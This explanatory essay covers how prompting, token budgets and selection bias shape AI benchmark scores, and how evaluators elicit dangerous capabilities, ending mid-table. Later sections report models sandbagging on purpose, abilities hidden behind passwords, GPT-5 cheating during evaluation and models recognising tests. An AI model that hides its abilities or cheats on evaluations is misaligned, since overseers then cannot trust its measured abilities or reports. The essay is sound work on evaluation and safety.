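A model's score on its best prompt can mislead anyone who will not tune the prompt. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested 16 models on many paraphrases of the same instructions. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest best-prompt accuracy, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all paraphrases. The paper recommends the best-prompt score for a developer building one fixed prompt into an application, and the average for judging how well a model handles varied wording.

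The harder problem is giving each model equal prompt-tuning effort. Tuning a prompt for one model and using it for all of them is not enough, because prompts transfer unevenly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested chess-puzzle prompts tuned for one model on other models. Of 49 such combinations, 31 improved the second model's score and 16 lowered it. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five others.

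*One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It found that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard. A developer could unintentionally have the same effect by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

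When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its headline comparison with GPT-4 used a different protocol for each model. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives Ultra's accuracy on MMLU as 90.04% with 32 chains of thought per question, just above an estimate of 89.8% for human experts. It compares this with the previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored with an ordinary five-exemplar prompt.

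The technical report's main table also has both models' scores under each protocol:

| Comparison | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | 2.8 |
| The headline comparison | 90.04% | 86.4% | 3.6 |

GPT-4 led when both models used the five-exemplar prompt, and Ultra led when both used the 32-sample protocol. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain either lead. The headline overstated Ultra's lead under the 32-sample protocol by less than a point, but it omitted GPT-4's lead with the five-exemplar prompt.

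The 32-sample protocol combined a vote with a fallback rule. If enough of the 32 chains agreed, it used their most common answer. Otherwise it used the model's greedy answer without a chain of thought. Google used separate validation questions to set the required level of agreement. Voting alone over 32 chains raised Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and the fallback rule added another 5 points. The full method raised GPT-4's score from 84.2% to 87.3%.

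Even the comparison with 32 samples for both models uses the method that, according to Google's report, gave Ultra its highest accuracy. A search designed around GPT-4 might have found a method that suited GPT-4 better, so this is not quite a comparison of each model at its best.

The GSM8K comparison in the same report has a similar problem. Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote over 32 responses. According to the text, the previous best of 92% used the same prompting technique, but the table lists GPT-4's 92.0% as the result of fine-tuning and a chain-of-thought prompt with five examples.

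### Six models and five prompting methods

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to equal effort. It applied the same five prompting methods to each of six models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical benchmarks. Two of the methods used DSPy, a framework for building prompts, to search automatically for better ones. One search tried 16 sets of up to three exemplars, and the other tried 13 combinations of rewritten instructions and exemplars. Both took exemplars from training questions and chose between prompts using separate validation questions, so neither used the test questions.

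| Prompting method | Average accuracy | Tokens added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's plain prompt | 60.5% | – |
| The same instruction in DSPy's template | 61.4% | 138 |
| The template with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% | 164 |
| Reasoning with searched exemplars | 66.5% | 1,741 |
| Reasoning with searched instructions and exemplars | 66.2% | 1,816 |

The request for reasoning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The two searches averaged 66.3%, about the same as the plain request, but added over ten times more tokens to the prompt than the plain request did. To test the role of reasoning, Aali and colleagues removed the request but kept the instructions and exemplars on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. GPT-4o's average rose from 19.9% without reasoning to 26.8% with it, and Qwen3 4B's rose from 8.7% to 21.7%.

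Using each model's best prompting method instead of HELM's prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points on average. Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, and four others gained between 4.8 and 7.0. o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, gained the least, at 2.3 points. It presumably reasoned under the plain prompt as well.

The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Whether a change is more than noise depends on the margins, which are 95% intervals here:

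| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 ± 2.7 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| | o3-mini | 77.1 ± 3.1 | 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |
| | o3-mini | 34.0 ± 2.9 | 34.7 ± 3.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 90.7 ± 1.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 84.2 ± 2.3 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 80.2 ± 2.5 | 91.9 ± 1.8 |

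On MMLU-Pro, Claude overtakes o3-mini, but the intervals overlap under both prompts, so the change in ranking could easily be due to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini's 13-point lead is well outside the margins of error, but the best prompts turn it into a tie.

With the best prompts, GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K is also clear. Gemini's 2.9-point lead with HELM's prompt is within the margin of error, which for the difference between two independent scores is √(2.4² + 2.3²) = 3.3 points. The best-supported reversal is between Gemini and Qwen3 4B. Gemini leads by 3.8 points with HELM's prompt, slightly more than the margin of 3.4, and trails by 7.7 with the best prompts. But Aali and colleagues limited responses to fewer than 200 tokens, so Gemini may have gained so little from the best prompts because the limit was too short for its solutions.

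These changes mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over the seven benchmarks. The six models then rank in the same order under all five methods: o3-mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, found similar stability. Across three prompts of increasing detail, the median model's overall score varied by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the strong and weak groups stayed separate.

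For these models, a shared prompt that asks for reasoning is a good compromise between the two ideas of fairness. With that prompt, five of the six models had average scores within half a point of their best, and Qwen3 4B was within 1.4 points. The compromise works less well on individual benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 67.6% on MMLU-Pro with the request to reason, 71.1% with searched exemplars, and 73.2% with GEPA, another search method that Aali and colleagues tried on that test.

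The searches never used the test questions, but "best prompt" in these results means whichever of the five methods scored highest on the test, so some of the 6-point gain may be luck. This effect is probably small with only five methods, but it grows with the number of prompts an evaluator tries.

### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each prompt. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 70% by luck and others below, and the evaluator reports the highest score.

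The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring prompt will score about 1.87 × 3.2 ≈ 6 points too high. The evaluator would report 76% and might conclude that the search had worked, even though no prompt was better than any other.

The errors would be independent if each prompt had its own 200 questions. Normally all 20 prompts share the same ones. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this does not help any prompt to win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts affects the choice. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is

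1.87 × 3.2 × √(1 − ρ) points.

Suppose the model always gets the same mark on some questions, whatever the prompt, and is right half the time at random on the others. If its true accuracy is still 70%, the overstatement depends on how many questions are of the second kind:

| | Standard error that differs between prompts | Expected overstatement for the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
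| 40% of marks vary with the prompt | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 14% of marks vary with the prompt | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

The last row uses Hua and colleagues' figure for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where 86% of questions got the same mark under every template. Sharing questions more than halves the bias in that case, but the remaining 2.5 points is still larger than many of the differences between competing models.

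This bias also makes comparisons unfair even when both models are tried with the same number of prompts, because a less consistent model gains more from each additional prompt. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 70%, but 40% of one model's marks vary from prompt to prompt, compared with 14% of the other's. After 20 prompts each, the less consistent model will appear to lead by an average of 1.7 points.

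Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on a separate, held-out set. A prompt that won through luck on the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second, so its new score is right on average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the reason for this split differs from the usual one in machine learning. The model cannot memorise the questions because its weights never change, so the split is there to protect the evaluator's estimate.

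Splitting the questions makes the score noisier. If the evaluator uses 100 of the 200 questions to choose the prompt, the standard error on the other 100 is 4.6 points, compared with 3.2 on all 200. Repeating the split and averaging the results makes better use of the same questions.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reporting a score after a prompt search, using eleven open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Reporting the highest score on the evaluation questions gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method.

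Part of that excess is the real advantage of the better prompts rather than luck, because the reference value gives almost equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. Another comparison in the same experiment separates the two more clearly. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompt on part of the questions, scored it on the rest, and averaged over repeated splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the highest scores on the full set, so luck probably added a little under a point here.

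The overstatement can be much larger when an automatic search reuses a few questions. In Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the software kept a rewrite if it scored higher than the current version. When the software used 16 questions to compare versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

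Using one prompt for every model still leaves some selection bias, because picking the top model from a leaderboard also means picking the highest noisy score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software engineering tasks, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking all 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, a score the paper estimated was 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

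## What a low score can show about a dangerous ability

Searching for the best prompt can make a model look slightly more capable than it is, but when the ability is dangerous, underestimating it usually matters more. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a company's network by itself. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, at least under that protocol, but if it fails, the developer has learned only that it did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts.

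Let τ be the score at which an ability becomes dangerous. An evaluator can show that a model *m* reaches τ by finding one protocol *p* with A(*m*, *p*) ≥ τ. To rule out the danger, the evaluator must show that A(*m*, *p*) < τ for every protocol that could come up in use, and nobody can try them all. Many safety decisions depend on this harder claim, because a developer who wants to release a model often has to argue that it can't do something dangerous.

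A success can also mislead, because the model may have guessed, remembered a published solution or exploited a fault in the scoring. An evaluator can often expose a false success by reading what the model did. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation, and its *Progress Report* (2025) notes that the reviewer detected many cases of cheating. Reading a failed run may show where the model went wrong, but it doesn't show how the model would have done with a better protocol.

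### How much a failure counts

Failure on a task is evidence that a model lacks the ability, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of runs. If a model fails all of five independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. With 60 failures in 60 runs, the limit falls to 4.9%. Even if the model succeeds only 4.9% of the time, someone who can try 100 times and needs only one success has a 99% chance of getting it.

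More runs don't help if the protocol is poor. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have an ability, and testing would reveal an existing ability with probability *d*. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to

(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

That probability is 33% when *d* is 50%, 9% when *d* is 90%, and 1% when *d* is 99%. When *d* is close to zero, failure is almost no evidence about whether the model has the ability. For example, Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 16% on object tracking with a direct prompt, which showed almost nothing about whether it could follow the swaps by writing out its steps.

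### A judgment of low risk that rests on inability

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

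A judgment made on this basis is only as reliable as the measurement of the models' abilities. If it rested mainly on strong safeguards, underestimating an ability would matter less, because the safeguards might still hold. METR's review can't supply the missing assurance about elicitation, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same weak point. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another listed limitation is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks.

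METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with extensive non-public data, it was hard to show that an ability was below a given threshold.

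### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Evaluators can't normally estimate *d*, because they don't know which abilities they missed. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities on purpose by training models to show them only when the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure the true level of ability, then tested how much of it various methods recovered without the password.

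The researchers used two kinds of model. The first was a standard password-locked model, which has learned to perform well with the password and badly without it. For the second, they adapted circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activations behind an output instead of training only on the output. This made the hidden ability harder to recover.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering did not. Prompting methods include few-shot examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that these models could not write the code.

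The difference between the two tasks may come from the length of the answer. A prompt has to get past the lock only briefly to produce the one correct letter a multiple-choice question needs, but a working program needs many correct tokens in a row, and the lock can interfere with any of them. If this is right, recovering hidden knowledge on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the same prompts would uncover a hidden ability to carry out long tasks.

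Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods works better than using one, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever the evaluator has the access to do it. But fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so a high score after extensive training on similar tasks may show what the model can learn quickly rather than what it could already do. This distinction hardly matters for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can train it too.

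These recovery results don't apply directly to models that nobody has trained to fail. A locked model has learned to give bad answers without the password, so the evaluator has to overcome that training. In ordinary under-elicitation, the prompt doesn't lead the model to do what it could, and asking for written steps may be enough. Steering worked well in He and colleagues' maths experiments, where the models had no lock.

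The ordinary case is also harder in another way. A password brings out everything a locked model can do, so the researchers know when they have found it all. An ordinary model that fails a long hacking task may need better tools, a larger token budget and several attempts, and researchers have no password to show them how well it would do under those conditions.

### What a user could do and what the model could do

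Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, which use much the same techniques for different purposes. **Human-bounding elicitation** puts an upper limit on what a person could get a model to do by prompting it, training it or building software around it. **Generalization-bounding elicitation** puts an upper limit on what the model might do if some input in real use triggers a dangerous behaviour that the evaluation did not.

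The first kind depends on comparing the testers with the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. If the team has more labour and skill than the terrorists, and the same access to published methods, its failure is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. The same team could not stand in for everyone who might work on a model with downloadable weights. Its result also goes out of date as people publish better methods, although a developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test and respond.

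The second kind is harder to establish because the ability can appear without anyone trying to elicit it. In one comparison by Hou and colleagues, more casual wording turned most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures into correct answers. The task was harmless arithmetic, and a token limit caused the initial failures, but an accidental change in wording could bring out a dangerous ability in the same way.

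Redwood Research considers two arguments that elicitation has set a valid limit of this second kind. One relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to comply with every request. If an ordinary model does badly on a dangerous task because it is averse to causing harm, that aversion will probably also appear in some of the tasks used for helpful-only training, so the training can remove it.

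The argument is weaker for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because a model could sandbag on only a few important tasks, and helpful-only training might never include those tasks.

The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model for the dangerous ability itself. It works only if the model also sandbags during training and training then corrects the sandbagging. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses a random five for training and the others for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test half. Training would then have no chance to correct the sandbagging, and the low test score would look genuine.

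Training may also fail to penalize underperformance. A model trained on human demonstrations learns to do about as well as the people did, using the same methods. But models often work differently from people. Redwood Research notes that agents in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that has learned to copy people could do worse than it would with its own methods.

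Developers have ways to detect sandbagging. A model that underperforms on a few tasks may leave a suspicious gap in an otherwise regular pattern, while one that underperforms on many gives its developer more chances to train the behaviour away. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging, but developers now need to test that assumption for each model. If a developer can show that a model is incapable of it, prompting a helpful-only version is probably enough, without fine-tuning for the ability being tested. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when the prompt tells them to, though this does not show that they do so unprompted.

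METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, partly because of the AI review of its reasoning. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in the measured abilities. This evidence is useful, but it depends on OpenAI's answers being accurate and on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions.

### Sorting the failures that remain

No evaluator can apply every improvement that users might later find. In its 2024 guidelines, METR proposed a shortcut. Evaluators make a moderate effort to improve the model's performance, then judge which of the remaining failures more effort would easily fix. This effort includes basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The model should also be able to write a chain of thought, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window.

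The evaluator first works on a set of practice tasks, then runs a separate final test and sorts the failures into three groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix and rerun, patch the run, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix such failures on the practice tasks |
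| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix the problem on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

Many failures from earlier sections would be spurious under these rules. Faulty scoring and wrongly set token limits are bugs, and failure to follow a simple format is a problem that a little training could fix. Difficulty with mental arithmetic or logic counts as a real failure only when the model has to do the work mentally. Ultra's direct score on object tracking would therefore not be evidence of inability, because the guidelines require the evaluator to allow written steps.

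Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate what a model can do, since a model that gets past a refusal may fail at the next step. METR accepts this risk because it aims to estimate what others could soon achieve. The larger problem is that deciding which failures are spurious takes judgment. A run that hits its token limit could be a bug, if the limit was set wrong, or a tradeoff, if the model was too careful, and someone who wants a low score has a reason to call the failure real. To address this, METR recommends, among other things, that a third party be able to check the transcripts. METR also says it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

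A companion protocol from METR turns the final test into a length of task. Level 0 contains tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level contains tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages up to get *L*. The time horizon in hours is then

*H* = 4^*L*/60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at levels 0 to 4 and on none above. That gives *L* = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised success by 25 points at both level 3 and level 4, *L* would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. A moderate elicitation gap can therefore change the horizon substantially.

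METR considers elicitation sufficient if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. It also recommends adding a margin for later improvements. As a very conservative bound, METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophe. This approach is reasonable because the evaluator doesn't have to find the model's exact limit if the measured score is far enough below the dangerous level.

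### Token budgets for agents

The margin has to cover the token budget's effect, which can be large. In the tasks METR had in mind, the model works as an agent. Software runs it in a loop, letting it use tools and showing it the results, until it finishes or uses up the budget. The budget covers the whole run, including what the model reads, unlike the reasoning-effort settings for question-and-answer tests.

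AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and Irregular, a security company, on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The software shortened older parts of the record so the agent could continue past its context window. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released before November 2025 gained less than newer ones.

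AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, converted such results into time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

That model would fall below METR's one-hour line with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. The comparison is rough, because AISI tested only hacking and calculated the horizon differently. METR's protocol would probably have avoided the problem, since it calls for a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If an expert earns $50 an hour, METR's rule would allow at least $100 for a one-hour task.

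A test with a fixed token budget is most likely to miss a model's ability to do long tasks. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that would take a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, measured by the fewest any agent needed. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

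Small token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the smaller budget for consistency would have underestimated both the newest models and how fast models were improving.

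### When a larger budget changes little

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether the same holds outside hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five other benchmarks. Every model used the same simple agent software and could submit answers repeatedly. A run counted as solved if any answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level to the largest tested.

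| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

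Of the two small gains at the bottom, the one on SWE-Bench Pro is small because the comparison started with a large budget, after most of the benefit had already come. AISI's follow-up reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly rose even with a budget more than 600 times as large. The HealthBench result is much better evidence of a limit, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that other software or another way of using the tokens might still help.

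The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The earlier hacking results also hold in a wider set of models. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

Generous test protocols can exaggerate what a user would get from a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when it did not. A hacker can often get such feedback by seeing whether an attack works, but someone with a hard question about medicine or chemistry usually has nobody to check the answers. The score without feedback is more relevant to that user, though even that score counts correct answers that the model later abandoned.

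A score can also stop rising because the test is too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, even with 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person up to 12 hours, so the suite could not show where the models would start to fail. In a follow-up, AISI estimated the time horizon of frontier models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure appears to exceed the longest task, which would make it an extrapolation. METR has had similar difficulties, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

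Agent software is a separate source of uncertainty. McFadyen and colleagues kept theirs simple and the same for every model, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how much specialised software would add. AISI could not say precisely how much of the hacking gains it measured came from the software rather than the models. It also notes that METR's results suggest scores on some software engineering tasks may not keep rising with very large budgets. For those tasks, a failure after a long run is stronger evidence of inability than it would be in hacking.

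## What an evaluator should report

To judge what a low score shows about a model, readers need to know the protocol that produced it. Since 2025, public bodies in Europe, the United States and elsewhere have set out what evaluators should record about elicitation. Their advice is mostly sound, but few published results include the recommended details.

### What the guidance asks for

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. The network is made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring, and it leaves most questions about agents to other guides.

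The Network treats scoring and prompting differently. Evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, because otherwise a difference between models may come from the scorer. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do, since evaluators learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that suits it badly. If the aim is to predict how a model will perform in a product, the prompts should resemble those the product will use.

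A scoring rule can be unfair even when it is applied to every model. Hou and colleagues' strict rule, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 zero for responses whose last number was right. Evaluators should therefore report how many of each model's responses the scoring software could not read. The Network gives similar advice, recommending that evaluators read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures by type.

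An evaluator who adjusts the prompt should divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five questions, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with the other 20% to 30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final score.

The Network calls tuning on the final questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small tests. They would leave 41 to 61 of FOLIO's 204 validation questions for the final score, and at 50% accuracy the 95% interval would be 13 to 15 points either way. Tuning on some of FOLIO's 1,004 training questions would be better, because all 204 validation questions could be kept for the end. Conclusions about the same story should also stay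 in the same set, or the sets won't be independent.

The Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they made their final choice. The settings include temperature, reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the rule for combining attempts. Evaluators should also name the company that ran the model, because two companies may offer the same model with different context lengths or store its weights at different levels of precision. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary with how a company's servers group requests.

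Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that calls elicitation "performance optimisation". According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft was released on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. The Network's document still links to the draft, so the final version had apparently not appeared by July.

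In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support the draft's advice to release transcripts and qualify claims, but they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, and evaluators can't tell the two apart from a single run. The researchers also want evaluators to report how much rephrasing the prompt changes scores.

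*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that AISI's researchers follow. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They also share negative results with colleagues so that nobody unknowingly repeats a failed technique. Readers outside the institute would benefit from the same information, because they can interpret a best score better if they know what else the evaluator tried.

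The EU's guidance is mainly about dangerous abilities. The safety and security chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to attain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises under-elicitation. It must also match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it.

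Under the code, companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office could therefore check whether a developer had tried hard enough to elicit an ability, but someone reading only the summary often could not.

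### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked which details were reported with the scores. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. An ordinary test passes their reproducibility check if the results include the temperature and the maximum response length. Tests of agents need a few more details to pass.

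| Missing detail | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Maximum response length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| At least one required detail | 96.5% |
| Evaluation plan and limits (agent tests only) | 100% |

Of the two basic settings, evaluators more often omit the limit on response length. This limit made an average difference of more than 30 points for the reasoning models that Ariel and colleagues tested on MATH-500. If a report omits it, readers cannot tell whether a tight limit lowered the score.

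The check is also lenient, because an ordinary test can pass without reporting the prompt, the exemplars or the number of attempts, the choices behind Gemini 1.0 Ultra's gain on object tracking. But Reuel and colleagues collected much of the data automatically from leaderboards and testing software, so some of the missing details may be in papers that their software did not read, and the true share of undocumented results could be lower than 96.5%.

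Developers and outside evaluators published results for the same 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' results included none of the basic details, while the outside evaluators' results included 16.6% of them on average.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party reported a score, so most scores can't be checked against a second source. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and on a test with 200 questions a difference of 5 points can easily be chance. Without both organisations' protocols, nobody can work out how much of a difference comes from chance and how much from the way each organisation ran the test.

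### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

Evaluators should also state whether a score describes performance on the test questions alone or on a wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) uses **benchmark accuracy** for accuracy on the fixed set of test questions and **generalized accuracy** for accuracy across all the questions that could have been in the set.

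The two need different error bars. Let πᵢ be the chance that the model answers question *i* correctly on one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of πᵢ over the *n* questions in the test. Let *W* be the average of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question, and let *B* be the variance of πᵢ from question to question. If the model makes *K* independent attempts at each question, the standard errors are

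- √(*W*/(*nK*)) for benchmark accuracy,
- √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)) for generalized accuracy.

Extra attempts reduce only the part that comes from *W*. To reduce the part that comes from *B*, the evaluator needs more questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, illustrates this with two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In Penguins in a Table, models solve word problems about small tables of data, and in Formal Fallacies, they judge whether an argument is valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both. Their results on the penguin task were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question than on Formal Fallacies, but varied more from one question to another.

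The two tests below show the consequences in extreme cases. Each has 100 questions, and the model answers 83% of them correctly. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 attempt | Benchmark accuracy, 10 attempts | Generalized accuracy, 1 attempt | Generalized accuracy, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 questions always right, 17 always wrong | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
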